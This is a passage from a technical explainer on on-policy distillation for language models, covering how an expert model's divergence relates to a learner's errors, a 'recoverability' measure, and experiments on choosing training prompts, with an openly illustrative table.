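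In other cases, the correction comes after the text has already gone wrong. In their third example of a confident error, the learner adds 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4 and writes 190. The right answer is 200, so once the learner has written "19", no next digit can make the answer correct. The expert gives 6 a probability of 60%, which would make 196, the sum without the final 4. A careful writer could still add the 4 afterwards, but the original mistake was in the first digit.

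When the learner has already written a long stretch of text, even the expert may be unable to continue it to the right answer. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines *recoverability* as the expert's chance of reaching the right answer from the text so far, and estimates it from 16 continuations. A learner that copied the expert perfectly from that point on would succeed no more often. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter expert fell steadily as the small learner's text it had to continue got longer.

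*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline on the learner's wrong answers. Its remedy is to train on all of a correct answer but only the opening of a wrong one.

Low divergence doesn't prove that the learner has succeeded either. *Less is More* (2026) points out that late in an answer, the expert's scores increasingly reflect how it would continue the learner's path, whether or not that path is right. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly found that in stretches of low divergence, the expert's likely tokens mostly continued the surface form of the text and showed less step-by-step reasoning.

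Recoverability before and after a token would help to tell these cases apart. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| What the learner has just written | Divergence | Recoverability before | Recoverability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive error | High | 80% | 20% |
| The right idea in different words | High | 80% | 80% |
| One more step in a hopeless argument | High | 5% | 5% |
| A wrong answer that follows from an earlier mistake | Low | 0% | 0% |

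The drop in recoverability is the cost-weighted disagreement for that token, with failure as the cost. Measuring it at every token of a 1,000-token answer, with 16 continuations per token, would take about 16,000 continuations. Measuring it only at tokens already flagged for high divergence would take fewer.

*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) found that nearly a fifth of a typical answer consisted of tokens whose divergence stayed high throughout training.

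### Choosing prompts

Outcome disagreement would favour prompts that the expert can solve and the learner can't. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a related experiment where a capable learner trained only on problems it was failing. The learner diverged less from the expert as training went on, but it also became less accurate on other problems. This is probably because the expert was scoring text that already contained a wrong step, and its scores may have reinforced the learner's reasoning. The experiment also skipped the supervised training that usually comes first, so the choice of problems may not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

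In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared targeted selection with uniform draws from the same pool of prompts. Choosing prompts by disagreement, or by how often the learner failed them, gave no consistent advantage. In one comparison, the uniform draw had the best average over four tests.

One explanation is that a learner can do nearly as well with a few prompts as with many. With 3,840 rollouts in each case, a learner trained on a single mathematics prompt scored 44.7%, and one trained on 3,840 different prompts scored 46.8%. The learner writes a new answer each time, so even one prompt leads to many different states.

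The source of the prompts mattered much more. Training on 48 prompts from a collection of hard mathematics problems led to a score of 42.8%, compared with 31.1% for 48 prompts from a collection of school-level word problems. The best source also depended on the expert. Wang and colleagues trained the same learner separately with a mathematics expert and a programming expert, and tested it on mathematics each time. With the mathematics expert, the learner scored 46.5% after training on mathematics prompts and 30.9% after training on programming prompts. With the programming expert, mathematics prompts led to 24.8% and programming prompts to 34.1%.
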